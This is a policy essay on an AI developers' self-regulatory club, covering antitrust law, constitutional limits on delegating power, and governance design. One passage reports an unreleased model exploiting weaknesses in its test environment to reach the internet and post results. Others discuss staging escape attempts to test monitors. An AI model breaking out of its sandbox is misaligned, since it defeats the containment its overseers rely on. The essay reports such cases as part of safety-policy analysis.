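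However, judges can't simply weigh safety against lost competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, saying that Congress had assumed in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who wants an exception for a particular industry should ask Congress.

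Companies are nervous because of the penalties. Suppose four developers have 10 million subscribers between them, and a court finds that an illegal six-month delay made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The subscribers have lost $120 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses, so the developers owe $360 million, and any one of them may have to pay the whole amount.

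### How standards bodies get into trouble

Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, didn't belong to the New York Stock Exchange but traded through direct wires to member firms. In 1959, the exchange told its members to cut the wires and refused to give him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). A boycott like this would normally be illegal, and the Court held that the securities laws excused it only as far as self-regulation required. Self-regulation didn't require shutting out a dealer without a hearing, and the SEC had no power to review the decision.

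In a later case, *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), government supervision protected the exchange from antitrust liability. The exchange's members had fixed the commissions they charged, which is a textbook antitrust violation. The Court allowed it because Congress had given the SEC authority over commissions and the agency had actively used that authority.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private group's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head wanted the code to approve its plastic tubing for electrical wires. The makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the group and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing. It said private standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and the procedures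 keep companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, gives standards bodies some antitrust protection, but only if they are open to interested parties, balance those parties' interests and offer a way to appeal. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages if it loses. The law covers testing products against a standard as well as writing one. SAFA might not qualify if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control it. Even if it did, the law would protect only the organization, so subscribers could still sue the three companies for triple damages.

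Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In a 2000 letter, the department said it had no objection to a program for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. A letter doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, and the department can later decide to sue.

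The US government currently has no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the previous guidelines at the end of its term, saying they were no longer reliable. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for ideas about replacing them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, urged the agencies to provide more certainty for joint work on standards and safety testing.

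### Sharing incident reports

Sharing incident reports is the easiest activity to defend. If one developer tells the others how its agents escaped from a test environment, they can all fix the same weakness and still compete on everything else.

The danger comes from business details included in an incident report. If a developer reports that "the model we plan to release in April" broke out of its test environment, competitors learn when to expect a launch. The American Action Forum points to Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and recently settled Justice Department allegations that its reports helped the processors raise prices and cut production. A club could reduce this risk by having members send reports to its staff, who would remove release dates, prices and customers' names before passing the reports on.

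Doubt about the law may already be limiting cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may discourage joint tests of unreleased models, where testing could prevent the most harm. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that US developers aren't working together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models' abilities. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep competitors away from unreleased models, so it is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the law.

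### Refusing to certify a rival

A certificate is riskier because a club can use it to keep competitors out. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association had refused its seal of approval to a new gas heater, and gas companies in the association wouldn't supply gas to heaters without the seal. The manufacturer said the tests weren't objective and its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue, even though it was one small company whose absence the public might barely notice.

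For AI, much depends on what happens to a developer that fails the tests. If SAFA merely withheld a label, customers could read the test results and buy the model anyway. But if Google's cloud business and the other large cloud companies agreed not to run any model without the label, a developer that needed their computers would be out of business, and the agreement would look like a boycott. CEI, a free-market group, endorses a list of practices that should get no special protection from antitrust law, including rules that exclude companies without a technical or investment-based reason.

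A club can protect itself by publishing its criteria in advance and having independent testers apply them. It should give a rejected developer reasons and an appeal to people who don't work for that developer's competitors. Silver's case doesn't require every private group to hold a hearing, and the Court said in 1985 that expelling a member without one isn't automatically illegal. Courts scrutinize a group much more closely if it controls something competitors need, as a club of the leading developers might.

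### Agreeing to delay a release

An agreement to delay models is the hardest kind to defend because it limits what customers can buy. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

In 1969, the Justice Department sued carmakers over an alleged agreement of this kind. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution, partly by agreeing not to install it before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting to the conspiracy. Their alleged agreement made the public less safe, whereas AI developers say theirs would make the public safer. But the carmakers had also presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and a judge can't easily tell from companies' statements which kind of agreement they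 have made.

An agreement to use the same safety test is easier to defend than an agreement on a release date. Suppose SAFA's members agree not to release a model until it has passed a test of whether it can escape human control. A company with a safer model can launch sooner, so the members still compete. If they agree instead that nobody will launch before September, a careful company gains nothing by being ready in June. An agreement to test every model for 90 days when the tests take only 30 is a harder case, because it combines a safety test with 60 days of delay.

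Antitrust law doesn't stop a developer from slowing down on its own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that few do because the companies face intense pressure to keep up, which could turn into a race to cut corners on safety. Companies may also jointly ask the government to slow all of them down, since the courts protect lobbying even when its aim is to limit competition.

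### The waiver debate

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for slowing AI development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this, which required no agreement with other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

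Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. They may have had different activities in mind. Companies can often work together on standards and testing under current law, as Altman suggested, but they probably can't agree to limit the rate of progress. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies.

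FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

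Some senators were more receptive. Even before Amodei's essay, they had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Lawfare has suggested that Congress could protect specific kinds of safety cooperation, or copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

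Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed an exemption. The most common view in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, was that the rule of reason can handle honest safety cooperation but that the agencies should offer guidance. Two experts suggested business review letters. One of them wanted the agencies to answer promptly but also pointed to the long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another expert thought that the engineers' case might forbid agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, and that weighing them would invite companies to offer other social goals as excuses.

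That last objection is a good reason to prefer a law to a waiver if the aim is to slow development. The Justice Department can explain in a letter how it reads the Sherman Act, but it can't create a safety defense that the Supreme Court has rejected. Congress can create one. It could also set the pace of development by law, so that the companies wouldn't have to agree on one. By November, Amodei had moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

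### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly backed it. They also say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

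In a longer version of the Associated Press story, Huamani (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior employees of several laboratories. The statement acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow its own work and, according to the Associated Press, don't mind if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to the companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

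The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Four executives who say that the industry should slow down haven't necessarily promised one another to do it, and Amodei wrote in his essay that some of the coordination would need the government's help. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result. But the public replies give them more evidence than most plaintiffs have, because competitors who conspire rarely announce their views on the same day. The court appears to have issued no ruling by early December 2026. Even if the case fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep SAFA from discussing release dates.

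### When private bodies hold public power

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring developers to join the club and giving it authority over releases. The club would then be subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to private parties who answer to nobody in government.

The doctrine's leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours that bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they controlled. A club in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop Meta from releasing a model would have the same defect.

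Congress tried again, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court approved the new arrangement. Boards of coal producers could now only propose minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

Recent cases about horse racing tested how much control the government needs over a private regulator. In 2020, Congress put a private authority in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety, with the FTC reviewing them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the law but couldn't rewrite one it thought unwise. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

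The courts then split over enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit accepted the new way of making rules but objected that the authority could still investigate, search and punish people, with the FTC stepping in only at the end. In June 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of its recent ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That ruling upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company estimates how much money is needed and a federal agency makes the final decision. It favors supervised bodies, but making estimates gives a company much less power than punishing its competitors would.

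### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The closest case to an AI club involves FINRA. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, of taking customers' money through improper fees, and a panel ordered it expelled. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it for violating an earlier order. That expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine without SEC review. It found that Alpine would probably win on this point, since expulsion would destroy the business before any government official had considered the case. The court didn't decide whether the rest of FINRA's system is constitutional, and it let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

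An AI club would have more trouble with this ruling than FINRA does. If the club blocks a model and the supervising agency needs four months to review the decision, newer models may have overtaken the blocked one by then, and the developer could argue that the review came too late to help. But if the developer may release the model during the review, the club can't prevent an urgent danger. The best solution is probably for the club's testers to report the danger and for a government official to sign a temporary order the same day.

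### Who appoints the regulators?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks even a well-supervised FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, bases this on the Appointments Clause, which governs how the federal government chooses its officers. The president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff do the work of officers, because they enforce federal law and write binding rules, but that nobody appointed them in either of these ways. The foundation made the same argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

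The appointments objection partly conflicts with the nondelegation doctrine. More government control makes it easier to argue that the agency is in charge, but it also makes the club look more like part of the government, whose senior staff must be properly appointed. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body, and the D.C. Circuit didn't accept the appointments argument as a reason to stop FINRA's case against Alpine. The objection is therefore a risk for an AI club but not yet a barrier.

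Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, takes a less absolute view in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces his summary. He sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government knows less about AI than developers do, its procedures are too slow for the technology, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than the US government. But he calls the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge. His reasons for using outside experts are stronger for testing, which requires technical skill, than for punishment, which an agency could decide itself using the experts' findings.

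### Which design is safest?

| Design | Antitrust risk | Constitutional risk | What it could do most safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely private club | Low for sharing incidents, higher for certification, severe for agreed delays | Very low, since it has no government power | Publish standards, share reports and offer voluntary tests |
| Supervised SRO | Low where a statute authorizes its actions and the agency reviews them | Moderate, especially for penalties | Test models and propose rules and penalties |
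| Public agency | Very low | Lowest of the designs that can block a release | Make binding rules and stop a release |

If the aim is to control releases, a public agency would be most likely to survive a legal challenge, and it could still charge the industry for its work. Congress did something similar in 2002 when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The board is formally a private nonprofit, and companies and brokers pay for it. But the SEC appoints its members, so it isn't really a club run by the firms it inspects. In 2010 the Supreme Court removed some of the members' protection from dismissal but otherwise let the board continue.

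If the industry is to keep some control, a supervised SRO is the best choice, as long as the agency can rewrite its rules and reviews serious penalties before they take effect. Having the agency appoint the SRO's leaders would help against the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, but it would give members less control over a body they pay for.

SAFA could write standards and collect incident reports as a private club, without a statute, as long as each member decides for itself when to release a model. Congress would have to pass a law before SAFA could block a release.

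## Could an AI developers' club work, and would it protect outsiders?

AI developers could probably run a club that shares incident reports and checks its members' security. They have good reason to, because governments and voters tend to hold the whole industry responsible for one company's failure. The club would be much less likely to protect outsiders from a catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for the worst risks and developers would bear only a small part of the harm.

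### Does one developer's accident hurt the rest?

One developer's model has already caused trouble for a competitor. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that soon after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department restricted the model's export and made the company switch it off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. OpenAI had powerful models of its own, so officials might have acted against it anyway, but neither company could count on the government to treat it separately from the other.

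Voters also seem to judge the industry as a whole. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted to pause AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. A pause would stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

An AI developer can gain customers when a rival loses their trust. A company that stops trusting OpenAI can buy from Anthropic, much as some drivers left Volkswagen for other German carmakers. Most nuclear utilities, by contrast, sold power in separate territories, so an accident at one plant brought the others no new business. Shared reputation is therefore a strong motive where developers fear the government but a weak one where they compete for sales.

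### What could a club offer only to its members?

Fear of regulation won't by itself keep companies in a club, because those that stay out also benefit when the club prevents a harsh law. FINRA solves this problem because firms must be members to trade. Demis Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body would eventually do something similar. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, Kahn reports, but once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States, which would require a law.

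Federal contracts are a weaker incentive that the president could offer sooner. Thomas suggests that agencies buy only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. But Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that such a program reaches only companies that want government business, and that strict rules might drive some of them away. Their study for the research organization RAND, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, draws lessons for AI from security rules in other industries.

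A club could also share access to powerful models. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use its Claude Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Such access is valuable and easy to withhold, but sharing it is legally risky. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the project could break antitrust law and become a front for a cartel.

Insurance helps sustain INPO, but it would do less for an AI developers' club. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for losses of up to 100. If inspections cut the yearly chance of an incident costing 50 from 10% to 5%, the insurer saves an average of 2.5 a year and can offer a useful discount. If inspections also cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing 10,000 from 0.2% to 0.1%, expected harm falls by 10 a year, but the insurer saves only 0.1 because it never pays more than 100. Insurers would therefore reward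 developers for preventing ordinary incidents but hardly at all for preventing catastrophes. They also have far less experience with AI accidents than with reactors, so they would struggle to set a fair price.

A club could therefore offer its members some benefits, but the most valuable ones, including the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball proposed, depend on the government.

### Is there a standard to inspect against?

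AI inspectors have much less to go on than INPO's inspectors, who know what a well-run reactor looks like. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that there is no settled science of testing frontier AI. Models soon get top marks on a test, which then can't be used to tell them apart. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model after it passes.

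OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered the risks that appeared when it tried out an unreleased model on long tasks. The model had instructions to post its results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but its test environment blocked internet access. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment, then posted the results. In response, OpenAI paused deployment and built new safeguards.

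Security is easier to inspect, because an inspector can check who has access to a model or whether the developer encrypts it. An earlier RAND study defined five levels of protection against model theft. Detailed rules work best when companies have similar systems, as the card-payment industry has found, and the leading AI developers resemble one another more than chemical plants do.

For the harder risks, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's procedures and its continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems too, but researchers found no improvement in emissions or accidents. INPO avoids this weakness by also watching control room crews handle simulated emergencies. An AI inspector could similarly stage an escape attempt and see whether the developer's monitors catch it.

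Developers could agree now on standards for security, monitoring and incident reports, but no one can yet test a model well enough to certify that it is safe.

### Can rivals inspect one another?

INPO borrows engineers from one utility to inspect another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer inspecting a rival might learn how it plans to train its next model. Technology companies already fight over trade secrets. Apple has sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they stole hardware plans. OpenAI denies the allegation.

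OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Testers can do this without learning how the other company built its model. But an inspector needs much closer access to check a developer's security, or to check a model that only the developer's staff use.

FINRA's approach fits AI better because its examiners work for FINRA rather than for another broker. Thomas also proposes that an AI club have its own full-time staff to test models and audit developers. Member companies would lend people only to the committees that draft rules. Inspectors could still take jobs with members later, so Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and a career path that doesn't lead straight to the developers.

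Spying would be a bigger danger for an AI developers' club than it is for FINRA or INPO. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organization with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. The club could hire neutral inspectors to deal with the rivalry between its members, but its security would need to be at least as good as the members' own.

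### Is the government a credible threat?

In the economic models, an industry polices itself strictly when it expects the government to step in if it doesn't. The Fable 5 episode showed that the US government can stop an AI model quickly. But the government improvised the restrictions and then negotiated them away, so developers may have learned to bargain rather than prepare for inspections.

CAISI, the obvious agency to check a club's work, is poorly placed to do so. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn also reports that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in power struggles over which agencies should lead on AI.

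Money is another problem. Thomas puts the yearly pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, which Congress doesn't let agencies offer. A team of 100 would cost $100 million a year, nearly as much as INPO's whole budget, not counting computing power. Some of SAFA's planners already doubted that CAISI could keep up.

According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems can't detect the risks of advanced models or judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate. This weakens the threat, because CAISI might not be able to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

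Public oversight can also weaken. Mitch and colleagues report that the staff investigating breaches of US health-privacy rules shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The legal authority for federal anti-terrorism standards at chemical plants expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

The government can credibly threaten to act against a developer whose model causes alarm, but not yet against a club that quietly sets weak standards.

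### Meta, open models and China

Every US nuclear operator joined INPO, but several important AI developers may stay out of a club. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Congress could make Meta join, but it has less power over Chinese companies. One of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a model that almost equaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

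Competition from outside the club makes strict rules more expensive for members. Suppose a month of testing costs each member 2 in delayed sales if customers wait, but 6 if some switch to a company outside the club. If membership is worth 4, developers will accept the delay in the first case and quit in the second. Customers sometimes switch to avoid safeguards. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on US models got in the way.

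Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder for a club to control. It can't recall a model once thousands of people have copies, and expelling the developer wouldn't affect those copies. Thomas would instead make the companies that offer these models to customers in the United States responsible. They could use only models on a government register, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. Cloud companies could offer closed foreign models only in versions that had passed the club's tests.

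Thomas accepts that determined individuals would get around these rules, but expects the rules to cover most business use. They might also influence developers abroad, as US drug approvals do, since few companies want to lose American customers. They wouldn't affect a model that a foreign government built for its own military. A club could survive without Chinese members if US law kept untested models out of most of the market, but it couldn't protect anyone from models developed entirely outside that market.

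### Would the club be strict enough?

A club protects outsiders best when its members would share the outsiders' losses. AI developers could lose customers or face lawsuits after an ordinary failure, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, so they would share some of those losses. They would not share the losses from a catastrophe in the same way.

Suppose stricter testing would cost developers 30 a year and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The catastrophe would bankrupt the developers, which are worth 2,000 in total, and cost everyone else 50,000. Testing would save the developers an average of 10 a year (0.5% of 2,000), so they wouldn't pay 30 for it, even though it would save society, including the developers, an average of 260 a year (0.5% of 52,000).

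Larger court awards wouldn't change the developers' decision, because the catastrophe would already cost them everything they own. Lawfare adds that the harm could be irreversible and that money couldn't make up for most of it. Regulators would therefore have to act before developers release a model.

The threat of a government takeover could work where lawsuits fail. The stricter testing costs developers a net 20 a year. If a takeover would cost them 100 a year, and adopting the tests would prevent it, they should adopt the tests once they think the chance of a takeover is above 20%. The government would first have to notice that the club's tests were too weak.

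This example treats developers only as investors. Their executives and employees would also have to live through a catastrophe, and some have publicly asked for a slowdown. But people who worry about a risk may still accept more of it than others would. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Any regulator has to tolerate some risk, but a developer gets most of the profit from taking it while other people face most of the danger.

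### The case against a club

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez supports his accusation of a cartel with two precedents. In 1975, the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three rating companies a special status. It never published criteria for other companies to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid these companies to rate their bonds, and the companies later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second precedent is from 1985, when European carmakers won a broad exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them.

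Issuers could choose between separate rating companies, whereas a club would have a common inspector. The rating companies' conflict of interest is therefore a better argument against the White House's Joint Commitment, under which each developer hires its own auditor, than against such a club. The objection about barriers to new competitors applies directly to SAFA, because its founders would help decide which models need evaluation and who may audit them. Gomez showed his commercial interest in Fortune (2026), where he promoted Cohere's models, which customers can run on their own systems, as an alternative to depending on a few dominant suppliers.

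In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He also asks who should decide when and how people use AI, now that armed forces use it in weapons and military decisions. A developers' club could test whether a model resists misuse, but it should not decide whether an army uses one.

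The Madoff case partly supports Steele, because the fraud took place in a business outside FINRA's authority. A club for the largest AI developers would similarly lack authority over some companies that adapt and sell their models. But the SEC had authority over Madoff's business and still missed the fraud, so adding a public regulator doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch a problem.

Other critics object that the discussion would leave people out. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust an organization that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

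The Cato Institute worries that a club would slowly turn into a government agency, as it thinks FINRA has. If the club can block a model, the Constitution requires close government supervision, and supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato would instead create several specialized private evaluators. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum requirements for all of them, so that developers couldn't just look for the most lenient one.

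Specialists might design better tests, and a mistake by one evaluator would do less damage. But the plan would spread a small number of skilled testers across several organizations. It is also unclear who would handle the risk of a model escaping human control, since no existing agency specializes in it.

### Speed, skill and money

Supporters reply that the realistic alternative to a club is a slow agency with underpaid staff. The Washington Examiner argues that AI moves too quickly for conventional federal rulemaking. Thomas thinks developers can write better rules sooner because they know the technology, but he concedes that, without pressure, a club's best strategy would be to write one acceptable set of rules and stop.

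Industry money would let a club pay skilled engineers what they could earn elsewhere. Congress could give an agency the same budget and freedom to hire, but Thomas notes that it never has, though it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organizations with both. He also expects developers to support enforcement, because each rule burdens some of them more than others and some developer will always want it applied to a competitor.

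On the risk of capture, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that technology companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organization would move some of it into a formal, public process. A Brookings commentary calls Hassabis's offer self-serving but useful if governments make the standards enforceable.

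These are good arguments for letting the industry pay and for hiring experts outside the civil service, but weaker ones for giving developers votes. The industry could fund an AI inspectorate whose leaders the government appoints, as with the board that oversees listed companies' auditors. The inspectorate could still consult developers about technical details.

### What other security regimes show

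Mitch and colleagues compared seven sets of US security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid and card payments. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, then rated four ways to protect advanced AI systems.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
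| Government approval for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgments, because Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to tell which existing rules had produced the best security. They also concentrated on theft, misuse and sabotage, so their ratings are of little use in judging whether a club could catch a model that misbehaves on its own. They advise choosing according to the danger. If AI could cause a catastrophe, strict government standards may be worth the burden.

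The electric industry is the closest precedent for a voluntary club that needed more authority. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, the industry formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers and got them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal commission approves and enforces them. Even so, a 2019 federal review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards left out some recognized good practices.

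The card-payment industry wrote and enforces its own rules without the government. It could do this partly because fraud at one shop costs the rest of the payment system money. But some automated scanners used to check shops missed known weaknesses, so shops with serious problems still got certificates.

An AI club could face a shortage of inspectors too. The federal program that approves cloud services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. If developers had to wait months for a 30-day test, they would have a good excuse to demand exceptions.

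### Who sits on the board?

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each getting a seat, which would make it harder for one large company to push through rules that suit it. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a new president couldn't replace them all.

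Under his plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This should keep out people either side distrusts, but it gives developers a veto. With five industry and eight independent governors, three industry governors could block a candidate everyone else supported. Over time, the board might fill with people developers are comfortable with. A safer rule would let industry governors comment on independent candidates but not vote on them.

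Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Hassabis also suggested independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Congress should write the independent majority into law, whichever groups hold the seats. FINRA's public majority dates from a scandal in the 1990s, and in 2026 FINRA asked to reverse it.

### Who picks the auditor?

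A developer shouldn't choose or pay its own auditor. An AI club could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. The supervising agency would approve the list of auditors so that members couldn't fill it with friendly ones.

Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If these companies sold $300 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% charge would raise $300 million. Developers that refused to join would still contribute whenever they used American data centers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate to keep the industry from underfunding the inspectors.

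Nguyen and colleagues go further and want the standards that define "safe" to be funded without any industry money. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organizations would run the tests. This would protect the standards from developers' influence, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would fund them instead.

Auditors also need access, which developers now grant one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that combine funding with access and cover models a company uses only internally. A developer then couldn't quietly withdraw funding or access after a bad report.

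### What should the club publish?

Publishing all of the club's findings would help attackers, since a detailed report could show them how to make a model design a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials with security clearance. They want the club to define these categories before it makes its first sensitive discovery, because governments tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague.

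The public version of each inspection report should name the developer, give the result of each main test and say whether the developer fixed the problems. INPO keeps its ratings secret to encourage candor, but at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant its private warnings achieved little until they reached the company's partners and regulator. An AI club could keep what employees tell inspectors confidential and still publish the overall result. It should also publish how it chooses the models it tests, so that smaller developers can see whether it treats them the same as its founders.

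### Who can overrule the club?

The supervising agency needs the power to make weak rules stronger. Thomas would let it ask the club for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, then write its own if the club failed to respond adequately. The agency could also enforce the rules directly against a developer and penalize the club for neglecting its duties. These powers would make the threat of intervention much more believable than it is under SAFA's current arrangement, in which no agency can overrule the founders.

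An agency with this much power could abuse it. Thomas expects its attitude to change with the party in power, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. He would limit the subjects on which it can change the club's rules, require it to give reasons, and allow developers to challenge it in court. Cato would also set deadlines for reviewing a decision to block a model, and decide in advance whether the developer could release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

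These powers would help an agency only if it could check the club's test results. It should be able to repeat some of the tests with its own staff and the same access to the models. CAISI could start by rechecking a small random sample, as independent engineers did with the audits in Gujarat.
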